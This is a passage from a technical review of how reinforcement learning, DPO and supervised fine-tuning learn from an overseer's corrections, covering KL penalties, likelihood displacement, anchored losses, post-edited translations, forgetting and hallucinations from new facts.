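The last two columns fit the odds formula's prediction that the better answer overtakes the worse one more often as the penalty weakens. At 0.1, the value used in the two earlier projects that supplied the models, DPO reversed few rankings. The best win rates came at 0.01 to 0.02, about where the migraine rewrite would overtake the original for a gain of one unit. At lower values the models got worse, and one broke down altogether. Only a narrow range of penalties was weak enough to let an unlikely answer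 overtake a likelier one and strong enough to keep the model coherent.

In RL the typical penalty is weaker still. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value where software can check the answers, while GX-Chen and colleagues call 0.001 common. At 0.001, a gain of 0.045 would be enough for the rewrite to catch up. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) uses a β of zero in its main experiments. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large open model, says that the best strength varies by domain and that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none. Shah and colleagues trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics with penalty strengths from 0 to 1, and lower strengths generally gave higher accuracy when the penalty was coded in a stable way.

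Other evidence supports keeping the penalty. When Shah and colleagues let the samples lag well behind the policy, as large systems do to save time, training without a penalty became unstable, and a β of just 0.005 stabilised it. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that removing the penalty during RL on a trillion-parameter model caused a catastrophic failure, as the probabilities computed by the sampling software and the training software drifted further and further apart. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that if the network cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly, a very small β can push it towards repeating a handful of valid answers.

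The direction of the penalty matters as well as its strength. GX-Chen and colleagues also derive the best policy for a forward KL penalty, which puts the reference model first:

$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

Here $\Lambda$ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the full rewrite earned a reward of 1 and every other answer 0, with β at 0.1. Under the usual penalty, the best policy would produce the rewrite about 6 times in 10²⁹. Under forward KL, it would produce it 90% of the time, because forward KL penalises a policy for abandoning the reference model's usual answers and hardly at all for adding a new one. Some existing systems may be closer to forward KL than their developers intended, since Shah and colleagues show that one widely used way of coding the penalty has, token by token, the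 gradient of a forward KL.

### The point and the wording

Applied to exact sentences, the argument would also rule out training the model to produce its own sentence reliably. That sentence has a log-probability of −30, so a 10-nat ceiling on the increase would keep its probability below about 2 in a billion, however highly the reward model scored it. An overseer normally wants the summary to convey "reduced, not cured", which many different sentences can do.

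Suppose that all such sentences together have a reference probability of $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, which is far lower than the 20% suggested earlier. Suppose also that each earns one unit more than any other answer. Since they share the same multiplier, the odds formula applies to the whole group:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{reduced})}{\pi^*(\text{other})} = \frac{e^{-5}}{1-e^{-5}}\times e^{10} \approx 150$$

The model at first makes the point in about one answer in 150, and after training it omits the point in about one in 150. This change requires a divergence of only 4.9 nats, which incurs a penalty of about 0.5 units, compared with 7.5 units for a policy that always wrote the overseer's sentence.

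GX-Chen and colleagues show that answers with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model, whatever the value of β. The overseer's sentence becomes about 150 times more likely, but so does every other sentence that makes the same point. With a probability of $e^{-70}$, the overseer's sentence will still never appear in practice. A weaker penalty would make the model state the finding more reliably, but would not make it any more likely to choose the overseer's phrasing over the others.

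If a developer does want the phrasing, the reward has to favour it. GX-Chen and colleagues propose adding a bonus to every sufficiently good answer, equal to β times the amount by which its log-probability falls below that of the most likely good answer. In the migraine example, a bonus of 3.7 units would make the full rewrite as probable as the minimal edit. They designed the method to preserve variety among good answers, and it can only reward answers that the model has sampled.

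The shared-content calculation assumes that the reward is for the content. A reward model that learned from overseers' rewrites might come to favour their style, and sentences making the right point in the language model's own style would then lose some of the gain. The calculation also assumes that the reference model makes the point often enough. With a gain of 1 and a β of 0.1, if the reference model makes a point less than once in about 22,000 answers, the trained model will still make it in fewer than half of its answers. Unfamiliar phrasing seldom makes a point that rare, but a fact the model lacks or an inference it never makes could easily do so, and in those cases the original argument applies again.

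Coverage theory leads to the same distinction. Chen and colleagues study best-of-N sampling, in which a system draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. They prove that their coverage measure, calculated with a comparison policy as the source, roughly determines how far the result falls short of that policy. Any policy that does the task well can serve as the comparison. If the comparison is the overseer, its sentences might be $e^{40}$ times more probable under it than under the model, and no practical N is large enough. But the comparison can also be the model itself, restricted to answers that say "reduced, not cured". Each of those answers is then about 150 times more probable under the comparison than under the model, and a few hundred samples are enough to find a good one.

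### What online reinforcement learning never samples

Everything so far concerns which policy is best, and training still has to find it. Online RL learns only from fresh samples of the policy's own answers, and the model would need about 4 × 10³² attempts to produce the full rewrite once, whatever the value of β. The point itself is different. At 0.7%, it would turn up in about 5% of groups of eight samples, the group size in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*

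Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this with a target much like an overseer's exact wording. They used RL to teach open models to produce a particular line from a film, rewarding them only when the whole line appeared. A 7-billion-parameter model that initially produced the line 3.5% of the time showed no visible progress for about 40 training steps, then reached 99.9%. Two smaller models that began at 0.48% and 0.31% reached only 10% and 0.7%. An 8-billion-parameter model that did not produce the line in 10,000 samples never learned it. When the researchers first fine-tuned the models on the line, which raised their starting rates to between 8% and 43%, all four ended above 92%.

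They then tried a denser reward that gave more credit the closer a sample was to the line, measured by edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other). The model that had started at 0.48% now reached nearly 50%. On a competition mathematics problem that another model solved 3.9% of the time, rewarding only the right answer raised the rate to 10%, while giving credit for five intermediate steps raised it to 92%. A correction could supply a similar reward, since a program can measure how close each sample is to the overseer's text or how many of the overseer's points it includes.

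Clay and colleagues conclude that a dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour that the starting model almost never produces. But in their successful cases, the starting rates were about one in 200 and one in 25, which are low but easily high enough for ordinary sampling to find the behaviour. When they first trained the mathematics model away from the right answer, its success rate started at zero and stayed there with either reward, although it learned to earn much of the partial credit. A denser reward helps when the model can already produce something partly right, but an edit-distance reward also gives credit for near misses. Models that could already reproduce the film line did worse with the edit-distance reward than with the all-or-nothing one.

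The view that RL mainly reweights what the starting model already does is prominent in work on reasoning, as *Primitives and Paths* (2026) notes. In six comparisons by Wu and colleagues, questions that only the trained model could solve made up at most 2% of its successes. Training still made the models much more reliable. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, one model's first-attempt success rate rose from 12% to 96%, although the original model could solve all of the puzzles given 2,048 attempts.

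They also trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics dataset, one with RL and one with SFT. SFT doesn't depend on the model happening to sample a good answer, because someone supplies the text. With 256 attempts per question, the SFT model solved at least as many questions as the starting model on all six benchmarks, while the RL model solved fewer than the starting model on four. On the Minerva benchmark, the RL model scored 41% with a single attempt and the SFT model scored 36%, but with 256 attempts the RL model scored 55% and the SFT model scored 67%.

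## What preference training does with a correction

DPO, like SFT, trains on supplied text, so a correction the model would never have sampled can still change it. Each DPO update also pushes down the probability of the draft, the model's own answer before the overseer corrected it. What the model learns depends on how long this push continues and which texts gain probability as a result.

### The gradient for a draft and its correction

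For a single pair with margin $m = \Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)$, the correction's gain over the draft since training began, the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the first term in the brackets pushes the correction up and the second pushes the draft down. The weight $\sigma(-\beta m)$ sets the strength of both. It starts at 0.5, because the margin starts at zero, and it shrinks as the margin grows. For the full rewrite of the migraine sentence, with β at 0.1:

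| Margin, nats | Rewrite against the draft | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 nats behind | 0.50 |
| 10 | 35 behind | 0.27 |
| 20 | 25 behind | 0.12 |
| 45 | level | 0.011 |
| 65 | 20 ahead | 0.0015 |

The minimal edit becomes as likely as the draft at a margin of only 8 nats. The weight is still 0.31 at that point, so training keeps raising the edit's likelihood relative to the draft's long after the edit has become the more likely of the two. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without the weight.

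A margin of 45 nats means that the rewrite and the draft are equally likely, but it doesn't determine how likely they are. The rewrite might have climbed from −75 to −30 while the draft stayed at −30. If the draft instead lost 20 nats, the two meet at −50, and the weight reaches 0.011 after the rewrite has gained only 25 nats. They could also meet at −90, with the rewrite less likely than when training began. The DPO loss is the same in all three cases.

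The terms in brackets favour unlikely text, at least at first. Raising the log-probability of a token with probability $p$ pushes its score up in proportion to $1-p$. A typical token in the rewrite, at 3 nats, has a probability of about 5% and gets an upward push of 0.95. A typical token in the draft, at 1.2 nats, has a probability of 30% and gets a downward push of 0.70.

When a correction and its draft open with the same words, the gradients for those words are identical and cancel, so training acts directly only from the first changed word onward. Any later words that match follow different text, so their gradients cancel only in part. For models that read images, Zhang and colleagues see this as a general weakness of corrections. They argue heuristically that a draft and its correction usually rest on the same visual evidence, so the parameters that process the image receive little signal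 about what went wrong.

### Whether the signal vanishes for unlikely corrections

Zhang and colleagues also claim that DPO's gradient vanishes when a correction lies far outside the reference model's range, but this is not true at the start of training. DPO implicitly gives the correction a reward of $\beta\,\Delta_\theta(y_w)$, which is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the correction's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. Zhang and colleagues let the reference model's probability tend to zero, which sends the reward to infinity and the gradient's weight to zero. This works only if the policy's probability stays fixed. At the start of training the two probabilities are equal, so the reward is zero however unlikely the text is. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) expand the DPO loss around this point in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct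 Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, likewise note that the reward "starts at exactly 0" whatever the initial likelihoods.

The claim would be nearly right if a developer first used SFT to raise the rewrite's log-probability to −30, then began DPO with the original model still as the reference. If SFT left the draft's log-probability unchanged, the margin would start at 45 nats and the weight at 0.011. Using the fine-tuned model as the reference would bring the starting weight back to 0.5.

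Yang and colleagues' account, in which the weight starts at 0.5 and then collapses, is more plausible for long corrections. If a 200-token correction gains an average of 0.23 nats per token over the draft, the weight falls to 0.01. So DPO does start learning from long, unlikely text, but it can stop early.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, P²-DPO, uses no overseer. The model answers once with the image plus a crop of the region it attends to most, and once with that region partly erased, and training teaches it to prefer the first answer. A second kind of pair contrasts answers to a clean image and a noisy one. With a similar amount of data, the method beat strong baselines that rely on human feedback. It suits errors that the model can fix by seeing the image better, which Zhang and colleagues distinguish from errors caused by missing knowledge. Pairs of the model's own answers can't fix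 the second kind because they don't supply the missing knowledge.

### Moving the reference model first

Yang and colleagues kept the overseer and moved the model. They call their method on-policy alignment DPO (OPA-DPO), and they tried it on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of the open model LLaVA-1.5. They took 4,800 samples from an existing dataset, each with an image, a prompt and a good answer. For each one:

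1. LLaVA wrote a draft.
2. GPT-4V, which saw the image, the draft and the dataset's answer, scored every sentence and changed as little as it could in the faulty ones. It sometimes introduced errors of its own.
3. The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA for two epochs (passes through the data) on both the corrected drafts and the dataset's answers.
4. They used the result as the starting point and the reference model for four epochs of preference training at a β of 0.1, with the corrected draft and the dataset's answer each preferred to the original draft.

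The preference loss had two extra parts. One trained the model to assign lower probability to the good answers when 30% of the image's pixels were masked. The other, an anchor, kept the good answers from losing probability.

AMBER, a benchmark of image descriptions, measures the share of answers that mention something not in the picture (the hallucination rate) and the share of the picture's objects that the answers cover.

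| Training | Hallucination rate, 7B | Hallucination rate, 13B | Coverage, 7B | Coverage, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 31.8% | 51.6% | 51.9% |
| SFT only | 23.2% | 21.4% | 52.8% | 54.1% |
| Preference training only | 22.6% | 27.5% | 48.0% | 50.4% |
| SFT, then preference training | 11.6% | 12.8% | 47.9% | 48.3% |

Combining SFT with preference training clearly worked best, and it stayed well ahead of preference training alone when the researchers halved the data. It is unclear whether SFT helped because it moved the reference model.

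On 200 heavily revised answers, Yang and colleagues found that preference training alone hardly changed the average log-probability per token, while the full method raised it considerably. They also measured the KL divergence between models at each token of these answers. In the 7B model, preference training alone moved the policy 0.039 nats per token from the base model. SFT moved it 0.276, and preference training afterwards moved it only 0.025 from the SFT model. They conclude that ordinary DPO cannot move a model far enough to reach an overseer's text.

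Those figures show that SFT accounted for most of the change in the policy, but not that the old reference was limiting preference training, which changed the policy even less after the reset. In the 7B model, preference training lowered the hallucination rate by 12.1 percentage points from the base model and by 11.6 points after SFT, so it achieved no more after SFT. In the 13B model, the reductions were 4.3 and 8.6 points, which fits the idea that SFT made the corrections easier to learn. On a second benchmark, Object HalBench, preference training alone cut the share of 7B answers with invented objects from 55.7% to 23.0%, compared with 28.0% for SFT alone. That result is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' view that effective learning from such corrections is "nearly impossible".

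The measurements are also evidence against an early collapse of the weight. If four epochs barely changed the corrections' log-probability, their implicit reward cannot have grown enough to stop the updates, though a steep fall in the drafts' probability could have stopped them. A simpler explanation is the learning rate, which scales each parameter change. It started at 1 × 10⁻⁶ for preference training, twenty times lower than the 2 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT.

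In the 7B model, hallucinations fell by about a third even though the overseer's corrections did not become noticeably more likely. The model seems to have partly learned what the overseer was trying to teach, which was not to describe things that aren't there.

The combined method involves more training as well as a new reference, and no run separated the two effects by putting the same model through SFT and then preference training with the original reference. Results from another group's method, HSA-DPO, suggest that resetting the reference is not essential. That group trained the 13B model with DPO on 8,000 samples corrected by GPT-4 and GPT-4V. Yang and colleagues class these samples as off-policy, but the hallucination rate was 13.4%, close to the 12.8% they reached with their own method.

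Some of the improvement also came from shorter coverage of the image. Coverage fell by 3.7 points in the 7B model, and sample descriptions left out the trees behind a group of walkers and the phone in a man's hand. On yes-or-no questions about objects, the model answered yes less often, so its precision rose from 89.1% to 95.6% while its accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6%. Preference training caused the loss of coverage, since SFT alone slightly increased coverage. LLaVA-1.5 is an old model family, so GPT-4V's wording might differ much less from a current model's own.

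There is better evidence for fresh samples in general. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) compared two ways of training a summarisation model with DPO. One drew new answers from the current policy in each of five rounds, and the other trained for five epochs on the answers from the first round. The model trained on new answers improved quickly, while the other levelled off early and got worse after one epoch. Since the reused answers were the model's own from before training, the experiment shows that pairs go out of date as the policy changes. This would affect any fixed set of corrections, however familiar its wording was to the model.

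### When the correction loses probability too

Because the DPO loss contains only the margin, training can succeed by its own measure while the correction becomes less likely. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. A small update shows how it happens. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and let $\eta$ combine the learning rate, β and the weight. Then, approximately,

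$$\text{change in } \log\pi_\theta(y_w) = \eta\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\!\cdot g_l\big)$$

$$\text{change in } \log\pi_\theta(y_l) = \eta\,\big(g_w\!\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

The margin changes by $\eta\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. But the correction loses probability whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, which happens when the gradients point in similar directions and the draft's is larger. If $\|g_w\|^2$ is 1, $\|g_l\|^2$ is 4 and their dot product is 1.5, the draft's log-probability falls by $2.5\eta$, and the correction's falls by $0.5\eta$ because lowering the draft also lowers the correction. If the dot product exceeds $\|g_l\|^2$, both gain probability. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues point out that DPO can raise the probability of both answers, as long as it raises the preferred one more.

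*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves a result of this kind for similar pairs. In its example, the preferred answer's log-probability rose slowly at first, then declined. One would expect this if the draft's gradient grows as its tokens become improbable, while the correction's gradient shrinks.

An unlikely correction paired with the model's own draft starts on the safe side of this condition, because its tokens have the larger gradients. A minimal edit is more exposed, because it shares so much with the draft. In 2024 Pal and colleagues proposed that pairs separated by a small edit distance cause displacement. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, tested that idea against a measure of their own, which compares the model's internal representations of the two answers:

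$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h^{+}_k,\; \sum_{k'} h^{-}_{k'} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h^{+}_k \Big\|^2$$

Here $h^+_k$ is the vector the network computes just before it predicts token $k$ of the preferred answer, and $h^-_{k'}$ is the corresponding vector for token $k'$ of the rejected one. The expression has the same structure as the condition above, in that it compares the overlap of the two answers with the size of the preferred one.

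They sorted pairs from two public datasets by this score, trained models on groups of 512 pairs, and measured how the probability of the preferred answers changed. The higher a group's score, the more probability its preferred answers lost, without exception on the main dataset. Edit distance predicted almost none of this change. Even in the groups with the most similar wording, the preferred answers usually gained probability. So two texts can differ by a few words without causing displacement, provided the model represents them differently. But those datasets consist mostly of separately written answers, so the result may not fully apply to a dataset of only small corrections.

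In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often longer than the preferred one. This could matter for overseers who correct mainly by deleting false claims, because their corrections are shorter than the drafts.

### Where the probability goes

Displacement is harmless if the probability moves to other good answers. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one update on a single pair also raised the probability of hand-made paraphrases of the preferred answer, with negligible effect on unrelated text. Training on a correction could likewise make other wordings of the overseer's point more likely.

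Preference training can also shift probability to a word that means the opposite of the preferred one. Razin and colleagues trained three models on single prompts that called for a one-word reply. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. The update acts along the difference between the vectors for the two words. "No" and "Never" both express negation, so subtracting one from the other removes much of it, and what remains can point towards a word with the opposite meaning. In the migraine example, the equivalent would be a model that learned to avoid "cures migraine" and wrote "prevents migraine" instead.

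Razin and colleagues saw the same thing in safety training. They sampled two replies to each harmful request from Llama 3 8B Instruct and preferred refusals to compliance. The model was already fairly cautious, so in more than 70% of pairs both replies were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the drop.

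Those replies were entirely on-policy. When the researchers instead used replies from a range of other models, labelled by human raters, the preferred answers gained probability and the model did not become less safe. In this case, a clear difference between the two replies mattered more than which model wrote them, which counts against treating on-policy data as the key to DPO.

Later work has found other causes of the same outcome. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of an already unlikely answer shifts probability towards whatever the model favours most, with side effects such as repetitive text. Making the rejected answer more likely before DPO reduced the problem. A draft starts out likely, so the effect should be weaker for corrections at first and grow as training makes the draft less likely.

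Nguyen and colleagues trace a related drift to the KL penalty implicit in DPO's loss, which approximates the real penalty only while the policy is close to the reference model. Further away, DPO can lower the probability of both answers in a pair and raise the probability of text outside the training data. They address this by reweighting the pairs. The reweighting assumes that both answers came from the reference model, which is not true of an overseer's correction.

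Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that the best answer can lose probability even at the minimum of the loss, with unlimited clean data, so displacement is not always caused by the optimiser's path. In their example, three answers have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has a single parameter that raises the first answer's probability as it lowers the second's. If most comparisons are between the first and third answers, training raises the probability of the first and so lowers that of the second, which is the best. Language models have billions of parameters but vastly more possible answers, so training on one prompt's corrections can lower the probability of another's.

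Displacement is still a problem for DPO-style methods. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a critical issue and, like Razin and colleagues, links it to pairs whose two responses are similar by model-dependent measures.

### Losses that anchor the correction

The usual remedy is to make the loss depend on the correction's own probability as well as on the margin. The simplest version adds an SFT term. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment this prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering the pairs raised the refusal rate more. Yang and colleagues' anchor instead adds

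$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_\theta(y_w)\big)$$

to the loss, which penalises the correction for falling below its starting probability and pushes harder the further it falls. Without the anchor, the share of the 7B model's descriptions that got stuck repeating themselves rose from 0.6% to 6.7%, and the hallucination rate rose from 11.6% to 13.2%.

In DPO, one weight controls both the upward push on the preferred answer and the downward push on the rejected one. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) gives each push its own weight, which depends only on that answer. *ACPO* (2026) uses asymmetric constraints to counter displacement in models that read images, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces DPO's KL divergence.

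D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested anchoring on corrections much like an overseer's. GPT-4-turbo minimally revised 32,000 answers by Llama 3 8B Instruct, and the researchers trained Llama on the pairs with several losses. One of them, APO-zero, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_\theta(y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

APO-zero, a form of anchored preference optimization, explicitly raises the probability of the revision and lowers that of the draft. On MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, the best APO-zero checkpoint gained 7.65 points over the original model, against 0.55 for the best DPO checkpoint and 0.65 for SFT. On a later version of the benchmark, the gap between APO-zero and DPO nearly closed, with gains of 5.95 and 5.05. Averaged over all 18 checkpoints, APO-zero was ahead on both versions, so anchoring probably helped,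 but it is uncertain by how much.

After training on these revisions, the model improved even though it still gave the drafts a higher probability than the revisions. As with LLaVA, the improvement did not depend on the model becoming likely to write the overseer's version.

Anchoring relies on the preferred answer being better than what the model would write. A loss that lowered the probability of both answers, and of the rejected one more, worked best when most of the preferred answers came from models weaker than Llama. An overseer less capable than the model could also write corrections that are worse than the model's own answers. Anchoring did not prevent a drop in score when GPT-4-turbo wrote new answers instead of revising the drafts. On the first version of the benchmark, the best APO-zero checkpoint scored 1.7 points below the original model, while SFT gained 2.45 points.

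### Post-edited translations

Translation agencies have collected corrections for years because human editors routinely fix machine translations before publication. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, point out that each fix implies a preference, since the editor meant the new version to be better. They trained Tower-Base, an open multilingual model, on 7,000 edited translations from English into German and 9,290 into Russian.

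They used IPO instead of DPO. The two methods are closely related, but IPO targets a fixed margin, while DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows. They also tried dCPO, which adds an SFT term to IPO, and ran each method with and without a separate round of SFT first. The scores below come from XCOMET-XL, a neural network that rates translations. The gap is the model's log-probability for the edited version minus its log-probability for the unedited one, in nats per token on test data.

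| Training | German score | Russian score | German gap | Russian gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.33 | 85.50 | 0.049 | 0.161 |
| SFT | 95.63 | 95.29 | 0.073 | 0.133 |
| IPO | 95.87 | 89.65 | 0.134 | 0.217 |
| dCPO | 95.67 | 95.55 | 0.124 | 0.240 |
| SFT, then IPO | 95.87 | 95.62 | 0.157 | 0.263 |
| SFT, then dCPO | 95.91 | 95.85 | 0.150 | 0.419 |

SFT followed by preference training again worked best, though in German its advantage over IPO alone was tiny. SFT produced a large gain in Russian because the untrained model often translated its instructions instead of the source text, so it first had to learn the task.

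SFT on the edited translations also raised the log-probabilities of the unedited ones, although the model never trained on them, and in Russian it raised them more. IPO alone widened the gap between the two versions but lowered the log-probabilities of both, which is likelihood displacement. SFT followed by preference training raised the edited versions and, in German, kept the unedited ones near or below where they had started. Berger and colleagues explain that preference training changes how texts rank against each other without necessarily making the better one likely. SFT makes the better one more likely. This would also account for Yang and colleagues' results without assuming an impassable KL penalty.

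The study provides little evidence about corrections that a model would be very unlikely to write itself, because Tower-Base assigned slightly higher probability to the edited German translations than to the unedited ones from the start. Its loss was 0.52 nats per token on the edited versions and 0.57 on the unedited drafts, which other translation systems had written.

The dCPO results come closer than OPA-DPO's to the missing comparison, because dCPO alone raises the probability of the correction without first moving the reference model. Compared with SFT alone, dCPO added 0.04 points in German and 0.26 in Russian, while SFT followed by dCPO added 0.28 and 0.56. This favours a separate round of SFT, but the models trained with SFT and then dCPO also had an extra stage of training, so the results don't isolate the benefit of the new reference.

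## Supervised fine-tuning on the overseer's own text

In both the image and the translation experiments, SFT did much of the work of making the overseer's wording more likely. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives a general objective for fine-tuning that shows why it can:

$$\min_{\pi}\; D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\mathcal{D}}\,\|\,P_\pi) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(P_\pi\,\|\,P_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $P_{\mathcal{D}}$, $P_\pi$ and $P_{\text{ref}}$ are the distributions of the training data, the policy's text and the reference model's text. The first term measures how badly the policy fits the data, and the second is the KL penalty. Plain SFT keeps only the first term, so with enough steps it can raise the probability of almost any text. It did this with the film line that Clay and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model had never produced before.

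### Where the update goes

For a single target token $y$, the gradient of the SFT loss with respect to the score $z_v$ of any token $v$ is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_v} = p_v - \mathbf{1}[v=y]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[v=y]$ is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token. Training therefore pushes the target's score up by $1-p_y$ and each other token's score down by that token's own probability. A target at probability 0.001 gets an upward push of 0.999, and a target at 0.9 gets 0.1.

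Suppose that in each case one rival token holds nearly all the remaining probability. If the scores could move independently, a small step would raise the first target's log-probability by about 100 times as much as the second's. But because the first target starts at a probability of only 0.001, it would still gain only a ninth as much probability in absolute terms. The model needs many of these large updates before it will write that token.

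Most of an overseer's unlikely tokens may have nothing to do with the error. In the migraine example, the minimal edit comes to 8 nats and the full rewrite to 45. If the correction itself accounts for those 8, the other 37 come from the overseer's phrasing, and SFT trains the model on that phrasing in the same way as on the correction. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that when a 3-billion-parameter model trained on a larger model's reasoning, the tokens whose probabilities changed most were mostly stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let".

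### Loss of other skills

Large updates can damage skills unrelated to the training text, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found less forgetting after RL than after SFT, even at equal scores on the new task. They also found that divergence from the starting model predicted the amount of forgetting.

One experiment tested whether the algorithm or the training text was responsible for the forgetting, using a small image task in which a network reports whether a digit is odd or even. The network can answer with any digit of the right parity, so many different sets of labels are equally correct. SFT forgot less than RL when it was trained on the correct labels closest to what the network already tended to output. In that task, at least, the harm came from an arbitrary choice among correct answers. An overseer makes a similar choice when phrasing a correction.

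Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* that style alone can cause forgetting. In their simplified model, "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are three tokens with one meaning, and a teacher who is always right prefers some forms to others. Each SFT update has a part that moves probability between meanings and a part that moves it between forms. RL that rewards only the meaning moves probability between meanings in the same direction as SFT, but it doesn't move probability between forms if the model starts with no preference among them. SFT fits the teacher's preferences among forms, which can shift the boundary between meanings and cause mistakes on an earlier task the model had mastered. The proof covers a linear model with two meanings and requires the teacher's preference among forms to be stronger for one meaning than for the other.

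In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in four language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. SFT on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter model made the models forget more of their old skills than RL on the same tasks did. Removing the KL penalty from RL usually made little difference, so they attribute RL's advantage to its use of on-policy data. When models were fine-tuned on their own correct answers, a lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but the models never reached the same score on the new task, even with more epochs.

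Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute that explanation. They reran experiments from both research groups, varying the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per update). On tool use, a gentler SFT run scored 1.03 points lower on the new task than the best-scoring run but kept 9.27 points more of the old skills. In one of Chen and colleagues' own settings, a different SFT run matched RL on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

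They then compared SFT with a form of self-distillation, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has the example answer in its prompt. For each method they picked the settings with the best combined score on new and old skills. All figures are percentage points.

| New task | Gain, SFT | Old skills lost, SFT | Gain, self-distillation | Old skills lost, self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
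| Science questions | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The methods performed about equally on science and tool use. SFT was clearly worse on the bar exam, and when Joshi and colleagues allowed a loss of at most 3 points, its best gain was 7.3, compared with 18.5. The losses were mostly in coding, following instructions, mathematics and refusing harmful requests. Multiple-choice scores were less affected.

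A low learning rate can therefore limit forgetting even without on-policy data, but it isn't a complete solution. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that lowering the rate alone left accuracy on the new task uncompetitive. Joshi and colleagues also used smaller batches, which give the model more updates in the same number of epochs, and this may partly explain the disagreement.

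How far the text is from the model's own writing also matters. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) found that models that had seen little of a domain in pretraining needed more aggressive fine-tuning and forgot more as a result. A full rewrite at 3 nats per token might need a learning rate high enough to cause forgetting, but this is a guess, because none of these experiments used overseers' corrections.

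KL divergence is not a perfect predictor of forgetting. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), an RL-trained model kept more of its old skills than an SFT-trained one, even though it had moved further from the starting model. Estimates of the damage from SFT also vary widely, partly because they depend on how the training was run. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured an average fall of 33.2 points in general abilities, far more than any of the tuned runs in the table.

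### Invented facts

Corrections that rest on knowledge the model lacks carry a separate risk. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted factual questions by whether Google's PaLM 2-S ever answered them correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts. It learned the unknown ones much more slowly, and as it learned them it got more questions wrong about other facts. A simple formula accounted for 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

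$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,F_{\text{known}} - 8.3\,F_{\text{unknown}}$$

Here $F_{\text{known}}$ is the fraction of the training set that consists of known facts the model has fitted, and $F_{\text{unknown}}$ is the same for unknown facts. Stopping after five to ten epochs avoided most of the harm, but largely because the model had not yet learned most of the new facts, so early stopping does not help when the correction is itself the new fact.

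Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment on newer open models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 8,000 facts it reliably knew and 8,000 it never got right. Its accuracy on other facts it had reliably known peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new ones. Accuracy did not fall this way when they left out the unknown facts.

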